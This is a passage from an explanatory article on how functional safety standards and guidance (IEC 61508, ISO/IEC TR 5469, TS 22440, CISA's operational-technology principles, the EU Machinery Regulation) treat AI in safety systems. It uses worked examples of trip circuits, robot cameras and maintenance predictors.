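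A third edition is nearly finished. Voting on the final text closed on 13 November 2026, but the new software part is still in development. IEC (2026) lists changes to that part, including new requirements for software tools, but the list does not mention the AI entry. For the general part, IEC (2026) lists a clarification of how the standard applies to AI, based on "software technology class".

The railway software standard, EN 50716, has a similar line on AI that people have misunderstood. A draft amendment of April 2026, published in part in iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications*, explains that the line is about functions that run in service and does not directly apply to support tools. The draft describes machine learning as valuable where truth tables and Boolean logic cannot fully express the requirements, which is close to Salay and Czarnecki's test. It also lists problems that nobody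 can yet be confident of solving, including deliberately misleading inputs and the familiar gaps in training data and verification.

### Three classes and six usage levels

The technology classes come from ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI in safety systems. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted it unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The report classifies AI by how well engineers can assure it and by what it does in the system.

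The class depends on whether existing safety standards are sufficient:

- **Class I:** Engineers can develop and review the component with existing standards.
- **Class II:** Existing standards are not enough, but engineers can identify additional methods that reduce the risk sufficiently.
- **Class III:** Existing standards are not enough, and nobody knows additional methods that would be.

One component can contain parts of different classes. For example, the software libraries that run a neural network are ordinary code and belong to Class I, while the trained model is more likely to be Class II or III.

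The usage level depends on how directly the AI affects safety. The table combines it with the class:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can make its decisions automatically | Existing standards | Existing standards plus extra requirements | No known way to assure it |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but only assists, for example with diagnosis | Existing standards | Extra requirements | No known way |
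| B1 | Only helps to develop a function that can decide automatically | Existing standards | Extra requirements | No known way |
| B2 | Only helps to develop a function that cannot decide automatically | Existing standards | Extra requirements | No known way |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | Existing standards | Extra requirements | No known way |
| D | Separated so well that it cannot affect the safety function | Existing standards | Existing standards | Existing standards |

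At levels A1 to C, training must end before the component enters service. Only at level D may it continue to learn in operation.

The table does not include SILs. A Class II camera at level A1 has the same entry whether its function is SIL 1 or SIL 4, even though the two require very different evidence. So unlike the aviation rules, the scheme sets no limit based on how bad a failure would be.

### A fitted line in a trip circuit

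Suppose a pressure sensor sends a current *I* between 4 and 20 milliamps, and engineers calibrate it against an accurate gauge. A least-squares fit gives the pressure in bar as

*p* = 1.26 · *I* − 5.1

The plant has to shut down at 15.5 bar, so the program is

`trip = not (3.8 <= I <= 20.5) or 1.26*I - 5.1 >= 15.5`

A broken wire gives 0 milliamps, which also trips the circuit.

This regression makes the safety decision, so it is at A1, the most critical usage level. Its two constants come from data, but engineers can check them against the sensor's data sheet. If the data sheet gives 1.25 · *I* − 5, the two lines differ by 0.01 · *I* − 0.1, which is at most about 0.1 bar in the permitted range. TR 5469 allows engineers to treat a model as Class I if they can analyse and verify its parameters after training. Existing standards are therefore sufficient for the fitted line, even at level A1.

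### A camera that stops a robot

One example in TR 5469 is a robot that carries materials around a warehouse. A neural network turns its camera images into a depth image, which gives a distance for every pixel. Conventional code converts this into a three-dimensional view, checks whether anything is too close, and stops the motor if necessary.

The learned part is again a regression. It does not have to recognise people, because the robot stops for any object, so there is no need to define a pedestrian. Existing standards for safety sensors also help because they express detection in measurable terms, for example by requiring a certain number of pixels to return a value within a stated tolerance.

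The depth network is level A1, like the fitted line, but Class II, because nobody can verify its parameters one by one. The report divides the work on such components into three stages: collecting data, training, and producing outputs in service. At each stage, engineers list the properties they need, choose methods to achieve them, and set criteria for accepting the result. For the robot, they have to define a correct output, check how the network performs in a warehouse unlike those in its training data, and decide in advance what counts as enough testing.

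None of this produces an error bound. As with the heater's learned temperature estimate, the average error in tests may be small, but the network might still output 3 m for a person who is 1.5 m away.

The example also takes the decision to use a camera and a network as given. Warehouse robots have long used laser scanners. Many of these scan only one horizontal plane and can miss a load that sticks out above it, so a depth camera may have an advantage. A team that followed Salay and Czarnecki's rule would have to show that more scanners could not solve the problem.

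### A maintenance predictor

A model that predicts when a generator's bearings will fail usually isn't part of a safety function, but it can affect how often one has to act. Suppose a separate conventional trip stops the generator if it vibrates too much. The trip rarely has to act if the model works well and staff replace worn bearings early, but it has to act more often if the model works badly. TR 5469 gives this kind of influence as its example of level C.

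If the trip develops hidden faults at a rate of *λ* per hour and staff test it every *T* hours, the average probability that it fails when needed is about *λT*/2. With one hidden fault per million hours and a test every year (8,760 hours), this is 0.0044, which meets SIL 2. If the trip has to act once in five years, it will fail to stop a dangerous vibration about once in 1,100 years. If a bad predictor lets bearings wear out so that the trip has to act every year, it will fail about once in 230 years. Engineers should therefore design the trip for the number of bearing failures they would expect if the predictor were useless.

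The usage level changes to A2 if the plant relies on a predictor to assess the condition of the trip itself, because the predictor is then part of the safety system's diagnostics. Suppose the predictor indicates that the trip is in good condition, and the owner then tests the trip every three years instead of every year. The probability of failure rises to 0.013, which meets only SIL 1.

Predictors can also become less accurate without anyone changing them. If staff replace a vibration sensor with a newer type that has a different offset, the predictor receives data unlike its training data. Plants often replace sensors and change their processes, so someone has to check the predictor after each such change.

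### The draft that would add requirements

TR 5469 is purely informative, so nobody can comply with it or violate it, but Ladkin warns that courts may still treat such documents as a guide to good practice. He also argues that its description of AI systems does not fit adaptive control. His example is a NASA aircraft with a neural network that adjusted the flight controls and could keep learning in flight. He argues partly that the report describes AI as producing predictions, while a controller produces commands. This is not a strong objection, because the report mentions prediction only as an example. But the report's table does not allow a network that influences flight control to keep learning in service, so the scheme offers no way to assure that aircraft's controller.

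The successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will have separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, engineers are to use the requirements together with existing safety standards. The comment period for the draft examples closed on 11 April 2026. In June, Reynolds & Moore's *ISO/IEC TS 22440 Inside the Standard* (2026), a notice for a webinar by a voting member of the working group, still described the specification as a draft and warned that its content might change.

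Under the draft scope in BSI's *BS EN IEC 61508-1 ED3*, the new edition of IEC 61508 applies on its own to Class I software, but applies to Class II only in combination with TS 22440. If the final text keeps this wording, a fitted line in a trip circuit can go ahead under the new edition, while the robot's depth network has to wait for TS 22440. The draft does not extend the standard to Class III software, although it allows SILs for the hardware that runs such software.

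Both documents will also affect engineers who use AI to write safety software. ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026) notes that the draft of TS 22440 has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. A language model that writes the code for a trip circuit is level B1, since the code will make decisions automatically. If engineers put the model itself in Class III, TR 5469 has no method for assuring it, even if they review every line it writes. That is too strict for a one-line program, which engineers can check completely without knowing how the model works.

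### What the security agencies advise

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* is joint guidance for owners of critical infrastructure, such as power stations and waterworks. Nine agencies from the United States, Australia and five other countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), published it on 3 December 2025. Operational technology means programmable systems that monitor or control physical equipment. The guidance is mainly about cybersecurity, but it also covers physical safety. It is voluntary and does not change any legal duties.

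Before adding AI, owners should ask whether "an established capability meets their needs". They should compare the options on security, performance, complexity, cost and effect on safety, and consider whether they have the staff and equipment to maintain an AI system. This is close to Salay and Czarnecki's decision gate, but it applies to the whole plant, not only to safety functions. The established solution can be a physical design instead of software. For example, a tank strong enough for the highest pressure its pump can produce may not need a pressure trip.

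The guidance includes a fictional assessment of a maintenance predictor for a generator. The predictor should detect failures 30 days in advance, reduce downtime by 25 per cent and cut maintenance costs by 15 per cent. The only risk the assessment lists is that staff might replace equipment too early. It leaves out the risk that the predictor misses a failure. It also doesn't compare the predictor with an established method, such as an alarm at a fixed vibration limit, although the guidance has just told owners to make that comparison.

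One requirement in the example is that false alarms are rare, which is hard to achieve because failures are rare too. Suppose an owner has 100 generators that each fail once in ten years, and the predictor checks each one monthly. There are then 1,200 checks and ten failures a year. If the predictor catches 90 per cent of the failures and gives a false alarm in 5 per cent of the other checks, it produces nine correct alarms and about 60 false ones. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to be below 0.8 per cent. CISA and its partners warn that false alarms distract operators and can lead to further mistakes.

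The guidance classes regression analysis as traditional statistical modelling rather than machine learning. It focuses on machine learning, language models and AI agents, but owners may also apply it to statistical methods. Its main focus therefore includes a neural network that estimates pressure, but not the fitted line in the trip circuit that estimates the same pressure. As in the aviation rules, the machine learning label is only a rough guide to how well engineers can check a component. A regression with 200 interacting terms may be harder to check than a network with three units.

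### Language models and the way back

The guidance is strictest about language models, which "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. The main reason is that they can make up plausible but false information. Developers also usually build in some randomness, so the same question can get different answers. An engineer can turn off most of this randomness, but the model may then give the same false answer every time.

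A plant owner would need to know how often a language model is wrong in that plant's conditions, including rare emergencies. Language models have improved a lot since December 2025, but better results on general tests don't provide that error rate. Most safety decisions in a plant also don't need language. A trip circuit, for example, compares a number with a limit, and a language model could only make that comparison slower and less certain.

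The restriction still allows some uses of language models in a plant. According to CISA and its partners, companies typically use them in business networks, possibly on data exported from the plant, while predictive models run closer to the machines. An engineer could use a language model to search ten years of maintenance reports for recurring faults, such as a relief valve that keeps sticking, then inspect the valve and decide what to do. This is useful as long as nobody assumes a valve is safe because the model did not flag it.

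Any process that uses AI needs a way to return to conventional automation or manual control. Owners should set minimum limits for the AI's performance and safety in advance, so that the plant stops using it if it falls below them. The agencies also recommend sending data out of the plant's network to the AI without giving the AI permanent access to that network. A maintenance predictor connected this way cannot send commands to the generator, even if an attacker takes over the predictor.

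Conventional automation is a better fallback than a human operator when there is little time. The guidance advises owners to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, but it warns that problems can escalate before operators notice them. Operators who rely on AI may lose the skills to run the plant by hand, so they need regular practice. Even skilled people can make things worse. TR 5469 gives the example of a driver who doesn't know that the road is icy, wonders why the automatic system is driving so slowly, and takes over.

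### Outside assessment in the EU

The EU Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023 and due to apply from 20 January 2027, requires an assessment by an independent body before a manufacturer can sell a safety component whose behaviour evolves, fully or partly, through machine learning. Manufacturers may assess most other machinery themselves.

The regulation thus allows some components that other rules would exclude. TR 5469 accepts no learning in service at levels A1 to C, and the draft aviation standard covers only offline training. A European manufacturer could in principle sell a safety sensor that continues to learn, if the independent body is satisfied. Under the regulation, such machinery must not act outside its defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct it at any time. A conventional runtime guard could enforce the limit on movement.

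It is debatable whether "self-evolving" includes a network trained before sale and then frozen. If it does, the warehouse robot's depth network also needs outside assessment. Otherwise, the manufacturer may be able to approve an unreadable network without an outside check, even though the network's errors can be just as dangerous.

The quality of an outside assessment depends on the assessor's criteria. The regulation will probably apply before TS 22440 is finished, so assessors may have to agree on suitable evidence with each manufacturer, as the FAA did with Collins Aerospace. Some assessors may then accept evidence that others would reject. A ban on learning in service would be more consistent, but it would exclude a sensor that could be shown to be safe.

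### Whether the exclusions cost lives

In *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*, Kindermann (2025), head of functional safety at the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs, raises the main objection to excluding AI. He writes that an engineer who used AI in a safety system today would have to justify the risk, but that engineers may one day have to explain why they did not use AI that would have prevented an accident. He adds that some people think this is already true for applications simpler than self-driving cars. He gives no figures, so his argument is informed opinion and not evidence that excluding AI has caused harm.

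In many cases, a plant can have the better detection without relying on it. Suppose that people step into a robot's path 10,000 times, and that a laser scanner misses ten of them while a learned camera misses 100. The owner can let either device stop the robot:

`stop = scanner_stop or camera_stop`

The two together then miss at most ten people, even if the camera also misses everyone the scanner misses. If their errors are unrelated, they miss a person about once in 100,000 times. If the owner replaced the scanner with the camera, the robot would miss 100 people. Requiring both devices to detect a person before the robot stops would be at least as bad, because a miss by either one would then keep the robot running.

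If the scanner alone meets the required SIL, the camera is an extra safeguard. TR 5469 assigns level C to AI that clearly reduces risk further and whose failure is not critical. But every false alarm from the camera stops the robot. If that happens 20 times a shift, staff may look for a way to switch the protection off, and they might disable the scanner along with the camera.

The objection is strongest where no conventional device can detect the hazard. A motion sensor cannot easily tell whether a worker among the pipes has collapsed or is lying down to reach a valve. A camera with a neural network might distinguish the two and call for help. As long as the owner keeps the regular patrols, a worker the camera misses is no worse off than before. If the owner cancels the patrols, the camera becomes a safety function and needs the evidence required of one.

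Such an alert may be too unreliable to meet even SIL 1, and the draft scope of IEC 61508 generally excludes systems whose required reliability is below that level. Kindermann reports that some people want only light regulation for such systems. He worries about developers who put some data into a system and are pleased when it behaves well. He suggests they should at least manage their requirements and software versions properly and prove that the concept works.
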